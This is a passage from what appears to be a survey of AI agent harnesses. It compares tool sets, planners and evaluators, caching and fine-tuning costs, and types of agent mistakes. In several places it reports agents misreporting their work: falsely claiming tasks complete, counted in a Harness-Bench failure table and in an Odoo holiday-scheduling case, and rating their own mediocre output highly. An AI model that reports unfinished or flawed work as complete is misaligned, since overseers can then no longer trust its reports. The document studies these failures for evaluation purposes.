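| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
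| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The largest Nemotron model did better with only a shell, at about half the cost on SWE-bench Verified, because it combined several operations in one command. The smallest kept calling tools from its training that this harness didn't have, and 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench ended that way. Size and general ability alone don't determine whether a model does better with only a shell. With only a shell, Mistral-Medium-3.5 scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, where a third of its runs ended without an edit to any file, but somewhat higher on Terminal-Bench.

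The separate tools in this harness also checked Python files for errors after each edit, so the number of tools wasn't the only difference in the comparison. But Yao and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between a model and its tools. In a harness called Goose, Qwen3.8-27B made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, nearly all to a file reader named "read" or "read_file". OpenCode has a tool with that name, and the same model made no such calls there. Other models in Goose read files through the shell.

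How a harness handles a failed call can matter as much as which tools it provides. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one image-editing task run with the model Kimi K3 in two harnesses. In both, the model started the image editor GIMP with a script that never told the program to quit, so the command hung. PI, a minimal harness, sets no default time limit on shell commands, so the command never returned and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline without a result. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. The model then worked out the cause, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and finished the task.

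PI still suits a model that manages its own commands. GPT-6 Astra set explicit time limits on more than half of its shell calls in PI, and it got its best scores with PI on two of the study's three benchmarks. Time limits and clear error messages are therefore an easy way to protect a model that doesn't take such precautions itself.

### Planners and evaluators

A harness can make the model write a plan, or give planning to a separate agent. Fan and colleagues tested the simpler version, in which the model writes a plan at the start and the harness shows it again at every step. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the smallest Nemotron model's success from 13.6% to 25.2%. It also reduced the share of runs that ended before the model had edited any file from 69% to 28%. For the largest Nemotron and Mistral, the plan lowered costs by about 30% because the models did less checking after their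 edits. Their success rates changed by no more than 2 points.

An Anthropic engineer used three agents to build complete applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product description. It avoided technical detail because a mistake there could spread through everything built on it. A generator then wrote the program one feature at a time. An evaluator opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and sent back a list of faults. Before each feature, the generator and the evaluator agreed on the criteria for calling it finished. One level editor had 27 criteria.

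The system used a separate evaluator because agents tended to rate their own work highly even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also lenient at first. It identified real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read the evaluator's logs and revised its instructions over several rounds, which proved easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

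For a request to build a program for making retro video games, the three-agent harness with Opus 4.5 cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the three-agent version was playable, though with faults. This is one example, judged by the person who built the harness, and the planner had made the product much larger than the one the single agent attempted. The comparison doesn't show whether spending the same amount on several single-agent attempts would have worked better.

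With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the build into features and kept one round of evaluation at the end. The generator then worked coherently for more than two hours on a music program, in a run that cost $124. The evaluator still caught important gaps, including a record button that didn't record. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the model can't do the task reliably by itself.

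Asking the same agent to check again seems to help less. When Kimi K3 declares a task finished, openJiuwen prompts it to review every requirement. Li and colleagues found that this prompt didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs they examined. In one, Kimi had to design a game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It had compared its output with the wrong frame of its own simulation and found no difference. After the prompt, it repeated that comparison over seven more turns, and the final picture still had 123 wrong pixels. Anthropic's evaluator could catch more because it tried the program itself and judged it against criteria set before the work began.

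### How much does the harness matter?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that, on long tasks and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the result more than the model does. They measure this with two variances. If *B*(*M*, *H*) is the score of model *M* in harness *H*, then

$$HV(M) = \text{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \text{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

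so *HV* measures how much one model's score varies between harnesses, and *MV* how much scores in one harness vary between models. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. *HV* averaged 18.5 and *MV* 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Moving from the barest harness to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model within a harness moved them by only 2.5 to 5.0.

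The ratio depends heavily on the choice of models and harnesses. The three models ranked close together on a public leaderboard, while the three harnesses were designed to differ widely. The barest harness had no trimming, retries or checks. The experiment is good evidence that these features help, but it doesn't show how much a developer would gain by switching from one finished product to another.

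Two benchmarks compare existing harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses on 350 programming problems. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 with each of two other models. In Harness-Bench, the gap was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models but 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B. Earlier versions of the two benchmarks reported spreads of 23.8 and 27.4 points.

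Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, and repeated runs to see how much of such a gap would appear without a change of harness. On the 45 hardest problems, each harness had the highest score with at least two models, and none was reliably ahead on average. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome on 13% of the problems, the same share as a rerun, while switching models changed it on 26%.

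A larger set of 445 problems let Liu and Han estimate the differences between harnesses more precisely. They compared each pair of harnesses on four models, and in eight of the twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points, and a difference above 2 was unlikely, even though mini-swe-agent offers only a shell and doesn't trim its history. Results were similar for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing, and on data analysis the order of the harnesses changed from one run to the next.

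The exceptions were the two large OpenCode effects mentioned earlier. OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points came with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a response reached the length limit and OpenCode didn't. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode's 14-point lead over mini-swe-agent shrank to less than 2 points on the larger set.

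### Why the studies disagree

The table shows the gap between the best and worst harness for the same model, given as a range across the models in each study. The figures from Li and colleagues are for Terminal-Bench 4, a newer set of command-line tasks, and those from Liu and Han are for the larger problem set.

| Study | Harnesses | Models | Runs of each pairing | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
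| Yao and colleagues | 7 | 10 | 1 | 5.0–39.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 or 5 per model | 5 | 1 | 6.3–27.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10.2–24.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8.5–13.0 |
| Liu and Han | 3 | 4 | 1 or 2 | 1.8–9.2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of harnesses. Liu and Han used three mature programming harnesses. In Claw-SWE-Bench, one small general-purpose harness, GenericAgent, came last with every model. Excluding GenericAgent and an automatically revised version of it shrinks the gap between harnesses from 24.3 to 10.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, and to 4.4 and 5.6 points for the other two models. In Harness-Bench, Goose and Nanobot accounted for most of the 39-point gap with Qwen3.8-27B. The other five harnesses were within 7 points of one another.

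The gap between the best and worst harness will also usually be larger among seven harnesses than among three, even if all are equally good, and single runs add noise to any such gap. Noise can't explain the largest gaps in Claw-SWE-Bench, though, because Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs on 350 problems.

A poor connection between harness and benchmark can produce a gap larger than any in the table. With a minimal connection, Zheng and colleagues' agent had to write its code changes as a formatted patch. It solved 19.3% of the problems, and 69% of its patches couldn't be applied. When the benchmark's software collected the changes from the edited files instead, the same model in the same harness solved 71.2%. Zheng and colleagues used this better connection for all seven harnesses, but readers of a less careful comparison could mistake a formatting problem for a weak harness.

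A setting can also reverse a ranking. OpenCode was the worst of three harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B in Liu and Han's test but the best of seven in Harness-Bench. Harness-Bench set the response limit to the model's maximum, which would prevent most responses from being cut off. This probably explains the reversal, although the tasks also differed. In Liu and Han's test, on problems where responses had been cut off, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts when they raised the limit, though this could be due to chance.

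Some pairings of model and harness can still differ by more than noise would explain. In Li and colleagues' test on Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 and 38. A rerun could erase Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands, but probably not its 17-task drop in PI. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes here as well, about eight tasks would change, and some of those changes would cancel out. The model maker's own harness isn't always the best choice either. Claude Code gave Claude its best score on two of three benchmarks, but OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its best score.

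Matching the harness to the model can still improve results modestly. Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 percentage points compared with using one harness for every model, but the average score, which gives partial credit, barely changed. A developer would probably gain more by looking for tool calls that fail, responses that end early and commands that hang.

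The harness can affect cost more than success. On the hardest problems, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but Liu and Han detected no gain in success. One cause of the higher cost is the fixed text that accompanies every step, which is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-swe-agent. A harness with less fixed text can still use more tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent took 141 steps on average to Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens because its history wasn't trimmed.

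## What does each option cost, and when does training pay for itself?

An agent usually costs more per case than a fine-tuned model, because it makes many model calls and resends its context with each one. A fine-tuned model costs more up front, and again whenever the task changes. Training pays for itself once the savings per case cover those extra costs. Researchers in a 2026 study of radiology reports estimated the break-even point at about 900 reports a year. Counting one week of staff time would raise it to nearly 600,000, and at the lowest prices of late 2026 the fine-tuned model might save nothing.

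### How an agent's bill grows

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Since the harness resends the context at every step, most of an agent's tokens are input.

Suppose the fixed text at the start, such as instructions and tool descriptions, has *P* tokens, and each step adds *d* tokens for the model's action and its result. The first step sends *P* tokens, the second *P* + *d*, and step *n* sends *P* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Over *N* steps, the total input is

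$$I = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[P + (n-1)d\right] = NP + \frac{dN(N-1)}{2}$$

A fixed text of 10,000 tokens is realistic, since Anthropic's set of browser tools alone adds about 6,600. If each step then adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 20 steps sends 580,000 input tokens and a run of 40 steps sends 1,960,000. Doubling the steps multiplies the input by 3.4, because the history term grows with the square of *N*, so an agent that takes unnecessary steps is disproportionately expensive. At Sonnet 5.5's normal price, the input costs $1.16 for 20 steps and $3.92 for 40.

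*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) tests agents on bookkeeping for construction firms, using simulated accounting systems, payroll software and bank portals. DeepSeek-V3.1 attempted 40 tasks five times each, and the 200 runs cost $2.98, or 1.5 cents each. The runs used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, so input made up about 97% of the total. Srivastava calculated that the same tokens would cost about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 with Claude Opus 4.8, before any discount for repeated text.

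Another model wouldn't use the same number of tokens, though. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 13,000 tokens per run on these tasks, a quarter of DeepSeek's 51,000. Opus 4.8's output tokens also cost five times as much as its input tokens, so output would make up about 13% of the $57, more than its share of the token count.

### What caching and trimming change

The discount for repeated text comes from prompt caching. The provider stores its computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later request starts with exactly the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models, 0.05 times on Sonnet 5.5 and 0.025 times on Fable 5.2.

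If the harness only ever adds text at the end, the provider stores each token once and reads it back at every later step. The stored text amounts to *S* = *P* + (*N* − 1)*d* tokens. With a storage price of *w* and a reading price of *r*, both relative to normal input, the run costs as much as

$$E = wS + r(I - S)$$

tokens at the normal price. The table applies this to the two runs above, with *w* = 1.25.

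| Steps | Input tokens | Equivalent with *r* = 0.1 | Equivalent with *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 580,000 | 113,200 | 86,600 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | 297,200 | 203,600 |

Caching removes 80% to 90% of the input charge in this example, but the longer run still costs more than twice as much as the shorter one. Caching also raises output's share of the bill, which would reach about 43% if caching cut Srivastava's Opus input charge by 80%.

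Measured savings vary more between providers. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on web research tasks with 10,000 tokens of instructions. In the best setting for each model, caching cut the cost by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching the whole conversation, because the conversations were short compared with the instructions. An agent that reads long files would gain more from caching the whole conversation.

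These savings depend on an exact match from the first token. PrivateGPT, an open-source program for questioning private documents, began its instructions with the current time, down to fractions of a second. Nothing after the time matched the stored text, so the provider processed all of it again. A developer fixed this by giving only the date. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Silent and Costly*, studied 120 caching defects in ten popular open-source agents, including OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose. Of these, 108 caused no visible failure and could be detected only from the usage figures or the bill. In one agent, a component that rebuilt the instructions at every turn raised costs by about 75%.

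Trimming the history can also stop the provider from reusing stored text. Suppose the harness in the 40-step example keeps only the ten most recent steps. Total input falls from 1,960,000 tokens to 1,090,000, which saves money if there is no caching. But from the twelfth step onwards, the text after the fixed instructions changes every time, so the provider can reuse only the instructions. With *r* = 0.1, the trimmed run costs as much as about 670,000 tokens at the normal price, more than twice the untrimmed run's 297,200. A harness can avoid most of this extra cost by trimming rarely and removing a lot at once. Zhang and colleagues found a similar mistake in OpenClaw, which removed old images after three turns and so changed text the provider had already stored.

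Stored text also expires. If a tool or a person takes more than five minutes to respond, the developer has to pay to store the text again at the next step, unless they paid twice the normal input price to store it for an hour.

### The cost of a dependable success

A cheap run saves little if it often fails. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, therefore combined cost with consistency. They gave agents 161 office tasks involving services such as email, calendars and customer records, and ran each task three times. If *C* is the average cost of a run and *p*₃ is the share of tasks solved in all three trials, then

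$$\text{cost per dependable success} = \frac{3C}{p_3}$$

The numerator is the cost of three trials. For Claude Opus 4.6, 3 × $0.63 divided by 0.708 gives $2.67.

| Model | Cost per run | Time per run | Solved in all three trials | Cost per dependable success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 189 s | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.47 | 86 s | 68.3% | $2.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 137 s | 60.2% | $2.69 |
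| GLM-5 Turbo | $0.11 | 53 s | 57.1% | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 86 s | 55.9% | $2.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 67 s | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.07 | 204 s | 42.2% | $0.50 |

Token counts alone predict these costs poorly. DeepSeek used about twice as many tokens as Opus but cost a ninth as much per run. GLM-5 Turbo was nearly as dependable as GPT-5.4 at about a fifth of the cost.

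The measure favours cheap models, however, because an unsolved task adds only the cost of its own runs. Suppose a person has to redo every task that the model doesn't solve dependably. Out of 100 tasks, Opus leaves that person about 22 fewer than Gemini 3 Flash does, but each of its runs costs 58 cents more. Opus becomes cheaper overall once redoing a task costs more than $0.58 / 0.224, or about $2.60, which is roughly five minutes of work at $30 an hour.

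Paying for more reasoning doesn't always raise the success rate either. GPT-5.4 wrote about 50% more output at its high reasoning setting than at medium, but solved slightly fewer tasks dependably. With the same change of setting, the share of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved dependably rose from 34.2% to 55.9%. Developers therefore have to test the effect of the setting on each model.

### A break-even calculation for radiology reports

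Fine-tuning adds a build cost *B*, which covers collecting labels and training the model. If each case costs *c*_g with a general model and *c*_t with the tuned one, the build cost pays for itself after

$$V = \frac{B}{c_g - c_t}$$

cases. This assumes that the two models do the work equally well and that the tuned model needs no further attention.

Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, made this calculation for reports on CT scans of the head. The task was to extract the age of any bleeding inside the skull. A report could mention recent bleeding, somewhat older bleeding, old bleeding or a mixture of new and old. Hospitals can use such labels to find patients for research or to check imaging software. The researchers proceeded as follows:

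1. They removed identifying details from real reports, and GPT-4o labelled 2,000 of them, 500 for each of the four classes.
2. They used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, on these labels. The training took 1 hour and 39 minutes on one GPU.
3. They compared the models on 100 other reports. Three radiologists had labelled these independently and then settled their disagreements.

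The tuned model reached a macro-F1 of 0.845, against 0.850 for GPT-4o and 0.667 for Gemma without fine-tuning. It got every label right on 85 reports, and GPT-4o did so on 86. The test may be too small to show a real difference between the two, especially on the rarer classes, since only five reports mentioned somewhat older bleeding and six mentioned old bleeding. The tuned model also learned GPT-4o's weaknesses, such as on old bleeding, where both had an F1 below 0.5.

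Fine-tuning helped only when the reports were real. The researchers had GPT-4o write 2,000 artificial reports, using real ones as examples, but a model fine-tuned on these scored 0.645, no better than the untuned Gemma. The artificial reports cost about $33 to make, compared with $5 for labelling the real ones.

An average report needed 808 input tokens, including the instructions, and 42 output tokens. At GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10 per million, that comes to $0.0024. For the tuned model, the researchers spread the price of an $8,000 GPU over three years of 4,000 working hours each and added electricity, which gives about 71 cents an hour. They estimated from published benchmarks that the GPU could process 4,500 reports an hour, at $0.00016 each. Building the model cost $4.88 for GPT-4o's labels and $1.17 for training, $6.05 in total. The break-even volume is then

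$$V = \frac{6.05}{0.00244 - 0.00016} \approx 2{,}650$$

reports, or about 900 a year for three years. If the hospital could wait for its answers and use OpenAI's half-price batch service, the figure would be about 1,900 a year.

GPT-4o classified each report in a single call, so the study compares two ways of classifying text and doesn't involve an agent. The study's break-even point is low mainly because the calculation includes few costs.

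### What the $6 build cost leaves out

The price of $0.00016 assumes that other work keeps the GPU busy for 4,000 hours a year. The GPU would need only 12 minutes to process 900 reports. The $6.05 also includes no wages. Someone has to prepare the data, check the results, install the model and keep it running. With a yearly upkeep cost *M*, and the build cost spread over *T* years, the break-even volume per year is

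$$v = \frac{B/T + M}{c_g - c_t}$$

The figures in the first two rows of the table are from Mansuri and colleagues. The other rows apply the formula to assumed amounts, with staff time at $100 an hour, and include only work that a hosted model wouldn't also require.

| What the calculation includes | Break-even volume, reports a year |
|---|---|
| Labels from GPT-4o and one training run | 900 |
| All 20 training runs from the experiment | 10,500 |
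| One training run and 40 hours of staff time | 585,000 |
| The same, plus 40 hours of upkeep every year | 2.3 million |
| A GPU bought only for this job, with no staff time | 1.1 million |
| A hosted model at GPT-6 Luna's price instead of GPT-4o's | None, since the hosted model is cheaper |

A single hospital is unlikely to produce 585,000 head-CT reports a year, and including expert labelling would raise that figure further. In the study, three radiologists read each of the 100 test reports. A resident labelled another 100 reports used during training, and a radiologist checked each of those. At two minutes each, these 500 readings would take nearly 17 hours of doctors' time. Only part of that time counts towards the cost of fine-tuning, because a careful hospital would need test labels for GPT-4o too.

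The last row matters most for a decision made now, because GPT-4o is an old model. OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027 and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Luna, and Anthropic charges the same for Claude Haiku 5.5 on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. With the study's token counts, a report would cost $0.0001, less than the estimated cost of running the tuned model locally. Mansuri and colleagues tested neither model, so their accuracy on this task is unknown. Luna would also lose its cost advantage if it wrote much reasoning before its answer, since 500 extra output tokens would raise the cost to about $0.00035 per report.

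Prices can fall quickly during the three years over which a hospital recovers its costs. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of that model, by roughly 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists large-scale document analysis and the classification of customer interactions, which fine-tuned classifiers often do, as work that could become economical. If the price of the hosted model halved every year, the hospital would need to process about 1.05 million reports to break even, instead of the 585,000 in the table.

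When both options cost a fraction of a cent per case, accuracy usually matters more than price. If correcting a wrong label costs $1, one extra error per hundred cases adds a cent per case, about four times the cost of processing a radiology report with GPT-4o. A slightly more accurate model is then worth paying for even if it costs several times as much to run.

The case for training is much stronger when an agent needs many steps to do the work. Suppose an agent's run costs 50 cents and a trained model can do the same job for one cent. The build cost of about $4,000, including 40 hours of staff time, pays for itself after roughly 8,200 cases if the trained model succeeds as often as the agent. Small trained models have done so in WebShop, but the fine-tuned model for Trainium kernels solved far fewer tasks than Opus. *Fragments* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, suggests that fine-tuned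 models may also need less reasoning and so fewer tokens, but gives no measurements.

### Speed, privacy and control over versions

An agent has to take most of its steps one after another. In Ye and colleagues' tests, an average run took between 53 seconds and almost three and a half minutes, depending on the model. The tuned radiology model averages less than a second per report, based on its estimated throughput. Caching shortens the wait before each response by a moderate 6% to 31% in Lumer and colleagues' best settings. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5.5 produces output up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. Speed matters when a person is waiting for an answer, but much less for a batch of documents that can run overnight.

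Privacy is a separate reason to run a model locally. Mansuri and colleagues note that patient information generally can't leave the hospital. An untuned open model run locally would also keep the information inside, but Gemma was much less accurate without fine-tuning. To build their model, the researchers did send reports to GPT-4o for labelling, after removing identifying details. Where the law or a contract only requires processing in a particular region, a hosted model may be enough. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing on its newer models, as does Anthropic for processing in the United States.

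A local model also stays the same until its owner changes it, so a hospital that has tested one doesn't have to repeat the tests when a vendor updates or withdraws a model. Users of hosted models don't have this control. When OpenAI shuts down a model, fine-tuned versions of it stop working too. GPT-4.1 mini and all its fine-tuned versions will stop on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it lists the notice date for this shutdown as 14 October 2026, three months before.

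The owner of such a model may not be able to train a replacement with OpenAI, which has closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers and won't let existing ones start training jobs after 6 January 2027. Until the shutdown, existing customers pay $0.80 per million input tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, eight times the price of GPT-6 Luna. When a model is shut down, an agent's owner has to retest the prompts and tools but doesn't need to train anything.

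### A company that stopped fine-tuning

Lease End, an American company that helps people finance the purchase of their leased cars, replaced a fine-tuned model with an agent. The model sorted customers' text messages into six categories, such as requests to call now, call later or stop messaging. Dan Bjornn, the company's data scientist, had championed fine-tuning because the task was narrow, the company had its own data, and he expected a small model to be fast and cheap. He explains in *Your Fine-Tuned Model Is Tech Debt* (Bjornn, 2026) why he changed his mind.

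In one case, the company told a customer that an adviser would call on Thursday at 2 p.m. She replied, "Sounds good," and the system said it was calling her right away. To correct such an error, the team had to collect similar conversations, generate more if there were too few, check the labels by hand, train the model and test it. Training took about an hour, but the whole repair took about a week. The repair could also bring back an older fault, which then required another round of repair. The team therefore put off fixing rare or less harmful errors until the next training run.

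Bjornn's team then moved the task into written instructions and supporting documents for a general model. When they found an error, they edited the instructions and tested the change on a collection of past conversations. He reports that this took less than an hour from discovery to release. Each message cost more because the team used better models, but the total cost fell because maintenance took much less time. The small model's speed had made no practical difference to customers.

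Savings on engineering can outweigh a larger model bill. Suppose each message cost one cent more and the company handled 3,000 a day. The extra model cost would be about $11,000 a year. If a repair had taken one person a full week at $100 an hour, three quicker repairs a year would cover it. In Volvo's estimates, too, the engineering savings exceed the extra model cost.

Bjornn also says that the new system was substantially more accurate, but he gives no accuracy figures, test size or cost breakdown. The company changed the model, the instructions and the structure of the system at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the agent design alone. Fine-tuning also doesn't inherently require a week per repair, and a team with a better process for labelling and testing might have been faster. But changing models was harder for Lease End than Bjornn had expected, even though the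 company owned its data, because each provider wanted a different format and number of examples, and the team was too busy retraining the old model to evaluate new ones.

Other companies are starting to train their own models. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* lists Thomson Reuters and Harvey, which trained models for legal work, and the insurer Travelers, which trained one for underwriting. These companies started from open models, so no provider can withdraw the models they trained. They also have expert data that general models may lack. They can use one model across many products or employees, which spreads the build cost over far more cases than a single classifier would handle.

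## What goes wrong inside the agent's loop?

An agent can make a mistake at any step, and the mistake stays in its context, where it can cause more mistakes later. Agents correct most mistakes that produce an error message, but they seldom correct those that the software accepts, such as a purchase that breaks a company rule. They often report the work as complete despite these mistakes.

### Two counts of agents' mistakes

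Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to sort the mistakes in 5,600 of their Harness-Bench runs by type. Two people also labelled 100 runs without seeing Luna's answers, and each agreed with Luna on at least 97. The table shows how many mistakes of each type the agents made and how many they fully corrected.

| Type of mistake | Found | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against a rule or a known fact | 614 | 94 (15%) |
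| Wrong tool, input or target | 729 | 655 (90%) |
| Responding badly to feedback | 263 | 160 (61%) |
| Going over the same ground without acting | 55 | 2 (4%) |
| Missing, inconsistent or duplicated output | 401 | 26 (6%) |
| Faulty check or false claim of completion | 962 | 7 (1%) |

These counts don't show how common each mistake is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose three runs that fell short for every one that fully succeeded. That choice probably lowers all the correction rates, but it can't easily explain why they range from 1% to 90%. A wrong tool call usually produces an immediate error message, while a faulty check produces none.

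Song and colleagues recorded only the first mistake that an agent failed to correct, so their counts leave out most faulty tool calls. The next table adds up their results for GPT-4.1 on 150 tasks in five kinds of work, before and after the tool improvements described earlier.

| First uncorrected mistake | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a tool's result wrongly | 14 | 6 |
| Not finding all the information needed | 13 | 2 |
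| Running out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| Not following the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Breaking a rule of the business | 4 | 4 |
| Losing track of its current location | 3 | 1 |
| All failures | 53 | 32 |

The researchers had already studied these tasks, so new ones would probably benefit less. Fixing one problem also exposed others. Failures to follow the user's instructions rose because some agents now got far enough into a task to make them.

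### Misreading the goal

The goal is a few sentences in a context that soon holds thousands of words of other material. The model has to turn those sentences into conditions and apply all of them at every later step, and it can easily miss one.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested agents in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. They set up a fictional company and gave the agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, only a shell and a few examples of Odoo's data. Sonnet scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, but scores fell as the number of conditions rose. In one scenario, an agent had to schedule an employee's holiday under a policy that days off should be consecutive. It scheduled separate days and reported that it had finished.

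Goals can also change during the work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent processes purchase orders while new chat messages change the rules, the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept working from the old rules. According to OpenAI, models before GPT-6 Astra sometimes made the opposite mistake, treating a mid-task message as a new goal and dropping the original request.

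The usual remedy is for the agent to ask the user. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waiting for a reply before consequential decisions. But an agent asks only when it detects that something is unclear, so it won't ask about a policy it has overlooked. Newer models aren't necessarily better at this. Judging as a user rather than from measurements, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

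### Making the wrong tool call

A model writes a tool call as text, so it can name a tool that doesn't exist or supply the wrong kind of input. In Goose, Qwen3.8-27B called missing tools and also used the image reader on text files 273 times across 153 tasks. Such mistakes are usually easy to fix. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash called a missing tool in Goose, the error message listed the available ones, and the model switched to the shell.

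Developers therefore have the harness check each call and return a specific error message. This works only for calls that software can recognise as wrong. In one of Ivanov and colleagues' scenarios, company policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent filtered by name instead, accepting any supplier whose name contained a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". The filter ran without an error and could have let the agent order from non-American suppliers.

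An ordering tool that checked the supplier's country would prevent this mistake, but writing such a check for every rule reduces the savings that made a general agent attractive.

### Misreading a result

Agents often treat a partial result as complete. In Song and colleagues' medical tasks, the tool for retrieving patient records returned only some of them by default. Agents proceeded as if they had the full history, and 10 of GPT-4.1's 11 failures on these tasks began with missing information. All 10 disappeared once the tool reported how many records existed, but the longer histories pushed four tasks over the 20,000-token limit. A larger limit would help but would cost more.

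Empty results are also easy to misread. Ivanov and colleagues asked an agent to scrap circuit boards damaged by condensation. The agent wrote that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, searched Odoo for a location called "Fridge" and found nothing. The boards were in the ordinary warehouse, but the agent concluded that someone had already discarded them. The search code was valid, but an empty result could mean either that the boards were gone or that the agent had searched in the wrong place. If Odoo had reported that no such location existed and listed the real ones, the agent would have had a reason to look again.

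A result can also be out of date by the time the agent uses it. On a travel site in *OSWORLD 2.0*, an advertisement moves continuously across the page. The agent correctly reads the position of the ad's close button from a screenshot, but the button has moved before the click arrives. The delay between the screenshot and the click causes the error, so reading the screenshot more accurately wouldn't help.

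### Losing information as the context grows

When the context grows long, the harness may trim text the agent still needs. Even if that text remains, irrelevant material around it can make the model less accurate, as with the averages that Song and colleagues' agents got wrong.

Agents can lose details during a long task. In an expense claim task from *OSWORLD 2.0*, the agent has to combine account codes from a guide, receipts from email, charges from a bank site and employee details from an earlier claim. Claude Opus 4.7 kept much of this information through a long run, but it submitted the claim with some wrong daily allowances and attachments.

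OpenAI warns that each summary can omit facts such as why an earlier repair failed. The common remedy is to store important details outside the summary. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's programming agent Codex can keep notes when the context fills up, and the earlier text remains searchable. This still depends on the model writing down the right details or searching for them when needed. In Fan and colleagues' tests, models often did not use a similar retrieval tool.

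### Repeating an action or stopping too soon

An error message helps only if it changes the agent's next action. The failed call remains in the context, and language models tend to continue patterns they find there, so the agent may repeat the mistake. In one Harness-Bench task, an agent had to recover a set of calibration certificates. Qwen3.8-27B, running in Goose, tried to open a text file with the image reader and an incomplete filename. At its tenth request it identified both mistakes, then repeated them in its next calls. The run produced 17 tool errors and none of the six required files. In OpenCode, the same model opened the file at its third request and scored 0.92 out of 1.

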